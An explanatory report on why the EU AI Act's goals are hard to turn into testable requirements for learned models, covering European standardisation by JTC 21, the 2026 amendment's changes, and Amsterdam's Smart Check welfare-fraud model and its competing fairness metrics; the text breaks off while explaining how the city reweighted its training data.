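# Why the EU AI Act's goals of safety, transparency, traceability and non-discrimination are hard to apply to machine learning systems

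## What the Act asks for and what a learned model is

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted it in 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. The phrase "safe, transparent, traceable, non-discriminatory" comes from the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a May 2023 press release announcing that two parliamentary committees had backed a negotiating position on the law by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The same sentence also includes "overseen by people" and "environmentally friendly". It described what the members hoped their amendments would achieve and was not written as a legal test.

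The final Act has no article for each word. When the European Union (2024) adopted it, the opening recital (recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles, which give a law's reasons but impose no duties) promised a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Safety is there by name, and non-discrimination comes in as one of the fundamental rights. Transparency and traceability turn up further down, attached to particular duties. Sorting the duties by goal gives roughly this:

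- Safety: Article 9 on risk management, Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 55 on the most capable general-purpose models.
- Transparency: Article 13 on information for organisations that use a system, Article 50 on telling people that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content, and Article 86 on explaining individual decisions.
- Traceability: Article 11 on technical documentation, Article 12 on logs (records of events that a system writes automatically while it runs), and Article 53 on documenting general-purpose models and their training data.
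- Non-discrimination: Article 10 on the data used for training and testing, plus the recitals.

The sorting is loose because some articles serve several goals. For example, the European Commission's *Article 13*, in the amended Act, requires the instructions for use to give the system's accuracy, which belongs to safety. Where appropriate, they must give its performance for specific groups of people, which belongs to non-discrimination. They must also explain how to collect and read the logs.

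The Act's articles also require transparency for different audiences. Under Article 13, a bank that buys a scoring system gets information about it. Under Article 86, a person whom the bank turns down can ask for an explanation. Article 50 covers anyone who talks to a chatbot or sees a deepfake. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it requires companies to tell people about the AI and put machine-readable marks on generated content. A company could inform one of these audiences well and the others poorly.

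### A law built like product-safety law

The Act borrows its regulatory approach from EU law on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Lawmakers write broad requirements, standards bodies work out the technical detail, and the manufacturer checks the product before selling it.

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work. If a company builds software for scoring loan applicants and sells it to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built and used its own software would be both.

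The heavy duties, Articles 9 to 15 among them, apply only to high-risk systems. A system can become high-risk in two ways:

- Its use is on the list in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, gives credit scoring, exam scoring and CV sorting among its examples of high-risk uses.
- It is a product regulated under the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside check under those laws. Software that reads medical scans can come in this way.

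Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this alone. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, outside assessment bodies currently have a role in Annex III only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. The company in the example would therefore assess its own loan-scoring system. A national authority can review the result later, and fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

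Ideally, the company would check its system against a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that explains how to meet a law. The Commission requests these standards, and they are cited in the EU's Official Journal. Providers don't have to use one, but those that do get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Without a standard, the provider must build the whole argument for conformity itself, and most of the standards for the AI Act are still unfinished.

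General-purpose models, such as large language models, fit this scheme badly because they can do many tasks and go into many systems, so the Act gives them their own chapter. It adds duties for models with systemic risk, its term for the large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, to help providers of general-purpose models. The Code sets out measures on transparency, copyright and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. Providers can use it to show that they comply, but only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the Act's timetable.

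The Act's requirements assume that someone can check whether a system meets them. That assumption mostly holds for a lift, because an engineer knows how much weight a steel rope can bear, but it holds much less well for a learned model.

### A loan rule written by hand and one fitted to data

Suppose a bank decides on loans by a rule that an employee wrote. The bank refuses anyone whose monthly repayments would exceed 35% of income or who has missed a payment in the past two years, and approves everyone else. A programmer turns this rule into a few lines of code. An auditor can read the code, compare it with the rule, and report a bug if the program refuses someone who has missed no payments and whose repayments would be 34% of income.

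Now the bank tries a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data and not from rules that a person wrote. The bank has records of 10,000 old loans. Each record holds three facts about the borrower: repayments as a percentage of income (*d*), missed payments in the past two years (*m*) and years at the present address (*y*). It also shows whether the borrower defaulted, that is, failed to repay. The model adds the facts up into a score *z* and turns the score into a probability of default *p*:

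z = b + w₁d + w₂m + w₃y

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Nobody at the bank picks *b* or the three *w*'s. A fitting procedure starts from arbitrary values, works out *p* for each old loan and charges a penalty for it: −ln(1 − p) if the borrower repaid, −ln(p) if the borrower defaulted. A prediction of 12% costs 0.13 when the borrower repaid and 2.12 when the borrower did not. The procedure then shifts the four numbers slightly in whatever direction lowers the total penalty, and repeats this until the total stops falling. Say it ends here (the numbers are invented):

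z = −3 + 0.05d + 0.8m − 0.1y

The bank refuses anyone whose *p* is above 15%.

Two people with clean payment records apply. The first would spend 40% of her income on repayments and has lived at her address for ten years. The hand-written rule refuses her, but the learned model gives her a score of −2, or a 12% chance of default, and approves her. The second would spend 30% of his income on repayments and moved in a year ago. The hand-written rule approves him, but the model gives him a score of −1.6, or a 17% chance of default, and refuses him.

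The weight on *y* came from the old records, and no employee decided that people who moved recently should find it harder to borrow. If young people or recent immigrants move more often than others, the weight makes borrowing harder for them on average, even though neither age nor nationality is an input.

An auditor can check the code that computes *z*, and it is probably free of bugs, but the auditor learns little from this because the bank never specified which applicants should get a loan. It supplied only old records and a penalty. Refusing the second applicant therefore cannot be called an error in the way that refusing someone at 34% was. The model estimated his chance of default at 17%, and even if he would have repaid, that would not show the refusal was an error, because most people at 17% would repay.

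Large hand-written programs, like learned models, often have vague specifications, and a hand-written rule can also discriminate. But a person wrote that rule, and other people can read it and object to it.

The bank can only test the model. It keeps back some old loans, has the model predict their outcomes and counts how often it is right. The result is always an estimate. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 test loans right, its accuracy is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or two percentage points either way. If only 50 of those loans went to members of a minority, the margin for that group is about eight points. The model could treat that group noticeably worse, and the test might well fail to detect it.

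The test data is also incomplete, because the bank only knows what happened to people who got a loan. It doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, and they are the ones a complaint would be about.

Test results also hold only for data like the test data. If the old loans date from years of low interest rates and rates then rise, the link between *d* and default may change, and the 90% would then be a poor guide to how the model will perform. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. Rising rates could also make the hand-written rule a bad one, but it would still do exactly what its author said it would do, whereas the only reason to trust the learned model was its results on old data.

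With only four numbers, a person can see why the second applicant failed by removing the term for years at the address and comparing the results. Commercial credit models may combine hundreds of inputs, and large language models have billions of numbers, none of which stands for anything as plain as "years at the present address". Reading those numbers does not reveal the reasons for an output. People instead use explanation methods, which produce reasons after the fact, and then have to ask whether those reasons are the true ones.

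EU lawmakers knew most of this. *Article 3* of the Commission's edition defines an AI system chiefly as a machine that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Commission's overview page says it is "often not possible to find out why" a system made a decision, and gives this as a reason for the Act. A recital in the 2026 amendment lists bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency among the risks inherent to AI systems. Writing a requirement that someone can check is harder than recognising these problems.

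### Three steps from a word to a test

To operationalise a goal is to turn it into something that people can measure, with a threshold for passing. It takes three steps:

1. Say what the word means for this system.
2. Measure it.
3. Set a threshold that separates a pass from a fail.

For the loan model, "non-discriminatory" might mean that the bank approves the same share of applicants in every group, or that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Each meaning leads to a different fairness metric, a number that compares a model's results or errors between groups. To calculate the metric, the bank has to decide which groups to compare, find out who belongs to them and choose the data. Then someone has to decide whether a gap of, say, three percentage points is acceptable. The bank can get stuck at any of these steps, and a good result at one doesn't correct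 a bad choice at another.

The Act mostly leaves the steps to others. In the Commission's edition, Article 9 requires providers to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable" and to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand, but it specifies neither. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and tells the Commission to encourage the development of ways to measure it, which suggests that good ones may not exist yet. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias but specifies no fairness metric. Article 12 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, and Article 13 requires operation to be "sufficiently transparent".

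The Act does set a numerical threshold in one place. It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Anyone with the training records can check that, but the amount of computation is only a rough stand-in for the harm the model could do. A goal taken through all three steps can therefore end up as something rather different.

There is a decent case for leaving the Act's terms open. The same articles cover CV sorting and software for robot-assisted surgery, and no single accuracy figure would make sense for both. A figure fixed in 2024 might also have become outdated, and Parliament said in its press release that it wanted a definition of AI fit for the systems "of today and tomorrow". Product law has long set broad requirements and left the details to standards. Whether that works here depends on whether anyone can define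 the terms for a learned model, measure them and set a pass mark, which is an empirical question. Each of the following cases covers what people took a term to mean, how they measured it, what they counted as a pass, and where that broke down.

### When the rules apply

Most of the duties in question do not bind anyone yet. The original Act would have applied its main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them back shortly before that date. It carries the date 8 July 2026 in the European Union's Official Journal, which published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later. Its recitals put the delay down to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The timetable is now as follows:

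| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans, for example on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Articles 53 and 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Article 50, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans from the amendment, and marking of AI-made content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
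| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |

Articles 9 to 13 and Article 15 do not apply until 2027 or 2028, so no authority has yet had to rule on whether a high-risk system meets them. Evidence on how the four goals work in practice therefore has to come from cities and companies that tried to apply similar goals, from experiments, and from the rules that already apply to general-purpose models.

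Systems already in use get even more time. A provider that lawfully sold a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It is unclear what counts as a change of design for a learned model. Refitting the loan model to last year's records would leave the formula on paper unchanged but could change a large share of the decisions.

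The amendment did more than move dates. Three of its changes bear on the four goals:

- It narrowed the term "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency stays out, so fewer systems embedded in products will be high-risk.
- It moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct reach. The Commission must write matching requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.
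- It widened the permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The original Act gave this only to providers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a extends it to deployers and to providers of other systems and models, if the use is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. A bank that does not know which applicants belong to a minority cannot easily measure how its model treats them, so this removes one obstacle to the measuring step.

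The new bans cover AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system was not built for such material, but could foreseeably produce it, must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Even these bans set no numerical threshold, so somebody will have to work out by testing how much reduction is sufficient.

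## The European standards meant to turn the Act's words into tests

Lawmakers left most of the work of defining these terms to two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC). Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, a few of them outside the EU. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose experts write the harmonised standards for the Act.

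In February 2026 the European Commission explained how the work is divided in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, JTC 21 drafts it, and the national bodies comment and vote. The Commission then compares the finished text with the Act and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers. They explain the law to the experts and comment on drafts, but write none of the text. The Commission says it has no power over the technical content of a standard that matches the Act and the request.

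### More than three years to the first standard

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and asked for the standards by April 2025, a deadline JTC 21 missed. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act and gave the committee until August. JTC 21 missed that deadline too, as the European Parliament notes in its guide to the timetable.

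The drafts also had problems of substance. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found problems mainly with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC temporarily shortened their procedure. A draft normally goes through a public enquiry, in which the national bodies vote and comment, and then a second, formal vote. Under the change, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes the enquiry skips the formal vote, and JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version. A standard could therefore be published, and bring a presumption of conformity, before JTC 21 had dealt with known objections to it.

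The draft on quality management went to enquiry soon afterwards and failed. The enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with too few national bodies in favour, both by number and when weighted by population, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). It also drew 1,288 comments, and JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle the disputed ones. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, EN 18286, on 12 July. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks digital regulation.

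A quality management system is the set of procedures by which an organisation runs its work, such as those for approving a new version of a product or handling complaints. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have one. EN 18286 sets requirements for establishing and maintaining one in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The software company from the loan example could follow this standard and get a presumption that its procedures comply. That presumption would not cover the loan model's accuracy or its treatment of minorities, because no harmonised standard addresses those yet. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

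### Where the other drafts stand

All the other standards the Commission requested were still in development that October. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet for companies in Luxembourg, lists the main drafts as of July. Together with ETUC's newsletter and the standards bodies' own entries, it gives the following picture ("prEN" marks a draft European standard):

| Subject | Draft | Latest known stage |
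|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Due at the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |
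| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Due at the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |

The work on Article 15 is hard to follow because the draft standards have been renumbered. In February 2026, Part 1 of a draft "trustworthiness framework" covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 has since given logging, transparency and human oversight a part each. *AI trustworthiness framework*, StandICT.eu's catalogue entry for the draft, now lists accuracy on its own as Part 4. JTC 21 is also working on methods for measuring accuracy in particular fields, such as computer vision and language processing.

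It is unclear which European standard, if any, will now cover robustness. The Luxembourg list has no European draft under that name. DIN, the German standards body, still calls Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness" in *AI trustworthiness framework*, its entry for the draft, but the summary underneath describes a text on transparency. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, but following it does not give providers a presumption of conformity. If no European standard covers robustness, providers will have to work out for themselves how well a system must cope with distribution shift.

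### A procedure or a pass mark

Some standards set a pass mark, for example that a lift's ropes must hold a certain multiple of its maximum load, and an inspector checks this by testing the ropes. Others prescribe a procedure for the manufacturer to follow, which an inspector checks mostly by reading the manufacturer's records.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) prescribes a procedure for managing risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider identifies the hazards of its system, including those from foreseeable misuse, and estimates how probable and how severe each harm is. It compares these estimates with its own criteria for acceptable risk, which must be objective. It then reduces the risks, tests the measures it used and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After the sale it keeps collecting information and reviews its decisions.

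Suppose two companies sell loan models, and each model approves minority applicants six percentage points less often than other applicants with similar finances. The first company has decided to accept a gap of up to three points, so its model fails and needs more work. The second has decided on ten points, so its model goes on sale. Both may have followed the procedure. The second company would have to justify its ten points, and the draft has an annex on evidence for such criteria. But because the standard sets no limit, an authority that objected would have to argue that the company had chosen its criterion badly, which is much harder than showing that a product breaches a fixed limit.

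Lawmakers left JTC 21 to decide how much risk is acceptable, but under this draft the provider would decide instead.

The drafters have good reasons for this. Like the Act, the draft covers systems too different for one limit to suit them all. It also applies to fundamental rights, and a section of an annex discusses how the protection of those rights varies. That variation makes a single limit even harder to set. Agreement is probably a problem too, because the national bodies rejected the quality management draft at its enquiry and numerical limits would give them more to disagree about. Articles 9 and 17 of the Act also require management systems, so a standard for those articles will consist largely of procedures. Other standards can still add specific methods for particular kinds of system.

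Procedures can also keep up with technology. The draft requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which it defines as what is currently accepted as good practice. If better ways of reducing a risk become normal, providers have to consider them even if nobody has rewritten the standard. This works where an accepted practice exists, but there may not be one for measuring bias. In the June 2025 outline of the bias standard, the convenor of the working group had written "help welcomed" next to the section on measures of bias.

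Under the Commission's own checklist for harmonised standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible so that anyone can verify compliance objectively. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The risk management draft might not pass, because it has clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence and lets each provider set its own criteria. But the Commission did cite EN 18286, which is entirely about procedures. Perhaps it applies the checklist loosely where the Act itself requires a management system. Its treatment of the risk management draft will be a better test of how strict it is, because that draft's lack of a pass mark affects which products people can buy.

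### How to standardise "strictly necessary"

That convenor is James Davenport of the University of Bath, whose group within JTC 21 drafts the standards on data and bias. His talk *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) gives "strictly necessary" as an example of a term that the drafters did not try to define. Article 10(5) of the original Act let providers use sensitive personal data against bias only as far as "strictly necessary", and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work effectively.

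Suppose the bank wants to know whether its loan model treats an ethnic minority worse. It could ask applicants about their ethnicity, or it could use published population statistics to compare approval rates between districts where the minority is large and districts where it is small. The second method needs no sensitive data about any applicant. It would probably reveal a gap of 20 percentage points, but it could easily miss a gap of three, because districts also differ in income, age and much else. Whether the bank "strictly" needs the sensitive data therefore depends on how small a gap it must be able to detect, which the Act doesn't specify. A standard could set a figure, but the committee would then be weighing applicants' privacy against the detection of discrimination.

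Davenport gave two reasons for leaving the paragraph out. First, it is a conditional permission, so no provider has to meet it to comply. Second, there was little earlier work to draw on, and the committee did not know enough, particularly about how to standardise "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled". He asked for help with this second problem. The first reason would apply even if the words were easy to measure, so the omission is only partly evidence that they are not.

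Since the 2026 amendment widened the permission, more organisations have to interpret those words than when Davenport gave his talk.

### The dispute over who decides

Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, called the delegation of "public policymaking on AI to a private body" deeply problematic. The group also said this was the first time standards had been used to implement requirements on fundamental rights. By its count, civil society made up only 9% of JTC 21's members. It complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025.

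The Commission answers that more than half of the committee's experts come from civil society, public authorities and universities or are independent. Both figures can be right, because the Commission's figure combines four groups. It comes from a spring 2025 survey answered by 146 of 195 eligible participants, and ETUC cautions that the sample may not be representative. Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. Independent consultants may also have clients with an interest in the outcome, and the complaint asked that consultants disclose their clients.

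A seat brings little influence by itself. In slides for a January 2026 event, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), the trade unions complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. The national bodies hold the votes, and the unions don't have 34 experts to send one to each. ETUC may submit a formal opinion on a draft, but it says this right has "limited teeth" and that it rarely uses it. The EU helps fund participation, giving ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million for all standards work, including AI.

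The texts are also hard to obtain. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that cooperate on them, and sell finished standards through their members. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited, which for the AI Act means EN 18286. It argues that drafts and minutes fall outside the ruling because they have no legal effect, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the working group has made most of its choices.

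The Commission defends the system by noting that EU product law has worked this way since 1985. Leaving terms open in the Act also lets engineers update a standard faster than Parliament could amend an act. The Commission adds that the work needs people who know the industry. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, companies that provide AI systems could not take part. An association of small businesses, not a big technology company, leads the working group on risk and quality management. Parliament or a member state can also formally object to a standard after the Commission cites it.

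The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the complaint on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve more of civil society. She also made suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use its powers to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures. She had already pressed for more openness in April, in a letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), where she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

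Her decision concerns the Commission's conduct, and the Commission can act properly within a bad arrangement. The record since 1985 doesn't settle the matter either. A standard for lifts mostly answers questions about physical safety, where people rarely disagree about the goal, but they do disagree about what counts as a fair loan decision. The Commission's review is also weakest on questions like that. An official can check whether a draft matches the Act, but many different drafts would match where the Act only requires risk to be "acceptable".

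The critics' complaint also needs some adjusting, because in the risk management draft the private committee leaves the biggest value judgement, how much risk is acceptable, to the provider. A more representative JTC 21 might write a better procedure, but companies would still choose their own limits unless the committee was also willing to set them.

### What happens until the standards arrive

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment was presented as a simplification, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". "Cosmetic" is a little harsh, since the narrower definition of a safety component takes some systems out of the high-risk rules altogether. Whether or not the Act overregulates,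 she has a point about its open terms, because the amendment did not define "acceptable" risk or an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

The extra time could still help if JTC 21 finishes its work. EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to citation, including the failed vote. If the transparency draft goes to enquiry in January 2027 and moves at the same pace, the Commission would cite it around the end of that year, leaving companies almost no time to adapt before the rules for Annex III uses start to apply on 2 December. A draft that passes its enquiry could move faster, and one that the Commission sends back could take much longer.

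ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission initially proposed applying the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were in place. The amendment set fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply whether or not the standards exist.

In the meantime, many providers may use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that is already available, but following it won't give them a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission examined the standard for Article 17 and rejected it because its concept of risk and its overall aim differ from the Act's. CEN and CENELEC still put it out for enquiry as a possible European standard outside the Act.

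Some organisations already assess the kinds of systems that the Act calls high-risk. For its report *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts in education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits. According to ETUC, the report shows that an approach based on fundamental rights is feasible and supports the trust that innovation needs. Interviews can show how organisations assess systems, but they are weak evidence on whether the systems treat people fairly, because judging that requires data on the people affected.

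Two human rights organisations published a guide to such assessments in December 2025. It recommends that organisations discuss how likely and severe the harms are before using a system, involve people it might affect, put safeguards in place and monitor them, and document everything. This is again a procedure, and the organisation using the system decides what result is good enough.

Under Article 41, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance to fill the gaps, but it said it would reconsider if JTC 21's finished standards did not satisfy the Act.

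## Non-discrimination: Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a machine learning model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted it to treat people fairly but had no standard to follow, so its staff had to decide what "fair" meant, how to measure it and what result was good enough.

Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The city gave them code, documentation and several versions of the model, but data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the records and sent back totals for each group.

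The city had good reason to be careful. In an earlier scandal over child care benefits, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It had used an algorithm to create risk profiles. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### What the city built

Normally, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.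 The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people must repay any excess benefits.

A flag alone did not stop anyone's benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

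The model was an "explainable boosting machine". Like the loan model, it adds up a contribution from each input, so staff can see how much each input added to a score, but the contributions can follow curves instead of straight lines. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and it flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin.

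The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the audit, points out two weaknesses in this data. The label "investigation-worthy" depended on staff judgement, so the model could learn any prejudice in that judgement. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

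### Four ways to compare two groups

To compare groups, the city needed four counts for each: people the model flagged rightly (true positives, TP), people it flagged wrongly (false positives, FP), people it should have flagged but missed (false negatives, FN), and people it rightly left alone (true negatives, TN). Three common fairness metrics use these counts:

- **Equal selection rates.** The model flags the same share of each group: (TP + FP) / everyone in the group.
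- **Equal error rates.** Among people whose applications are fine, the model flags the same share of each group: FP / (FP + TN), the false positive rate. Among people whose applications do need investigating, it misses the same share: FN / (FN + TP).
- **Equal precision.** Among the people the model flags, the same share of each group deserved it: TP / (TP + FP).

Amsterdam chose a fourth metric, the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags (FP / everyone in the group). It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it thought precision measured efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

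Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model show how much depends on this choice:

| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse than Dutch applicants on every metric except precision. The model was wrong 40% of the time when it flagged a Dutch applicant, compared with 33% for a non-Dutch applicant. Someone who measured only precision could have reported that the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

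The city's own metric has a drawback too, because a model can satisfy it while wrongly flagging a larger share of blameless applicants in one group than in another. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 400 applications in the first and 200 in the second need investigating. If the model wrongly flags 100 people in each group, it passes the city's test perfectly, but it has flagged 17% of the blameless applicants in the first group (100 of 600) and 12.5% in the second (100 of 800).

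### Why no model can satisfy them all

Keep the same two groups, with base rates of 40% and 20% (the base rate is the share of a group for whom the thing being predicted is true). Suppose a model finds 60% of the true cases in both groups, and 60% of its flags are right in both. That sounds even-handed, but the counts are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 400 | 200 |
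| True cases found (60%) | 240 | 120 |
| All flags (60% of them right) | 400 | 200 |
| False alarms | 160 | 80 |
| Blameless people | 600 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 27% | 10% |

A blameless person in group A is more than two and a half times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. Cutting the false alarms in A to 60 would lower its false positive rate to 10%. If the model still found 240 true cases there, 80% of its flags in A would be right, compared with 60% in B, so precision would be unequal.

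This is true of any model, as a little algebra shows. Call the base rate *p*, the precision *v* and the share of true cases found *t*. In a group of *N* people, the model finds *ptN* true cases. Since a share *v* of its flags are right, it makes (1 − *v*)/*v* false alarms for every true case it finds. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − *p*)*N* blameless people gives

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

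If *v* and *t* are the same in both groups, any difference in their false positive rates must come from *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.67 for A and 0.25 for B. Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had proved a related result for risk scores in 2016.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the model makes no false alarms, because *v* is then 1 and both false positive rates are zero. When the base rates are close, the conflict may be too small to matter.

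Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates when groups have different base rates. A group's selection rate is *pt* plus (1 − *p*) times its false positive rate, where *p* is its base rate and *t* is its true positive rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same *t* and the same false positive rate, their selection rates can match only when *t* equals the false positive rate. The model would then flag guilty and blameless people at the same rate, so it would be useless for detecting fraud.

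A badly made model can improve on several bias metrics at once, even though the algebra rules out a perfect result on all of them. Lighthouse therefore goes too far when it writes that reducing bias on one metric "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

The base rates may also be unreliable. Lighthouse's percentages imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in that data were labelled worth investigating. Some of that gap may reflect how city staff judged the cases, and the algebra holds whether or not the labels are right.

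### The correction

In May 2022 Amsterdam ran the first version of its model on about eleven months of recent applications. Staff rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

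The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose there are 1,000 past cases (the numbers are invented). Of 600 Western applicants, 300 were investigation-worthy, or 50%, and of 400 non-Western applicants, 260 were, or 65%. A common formula gives each case a weight that removes this difference:

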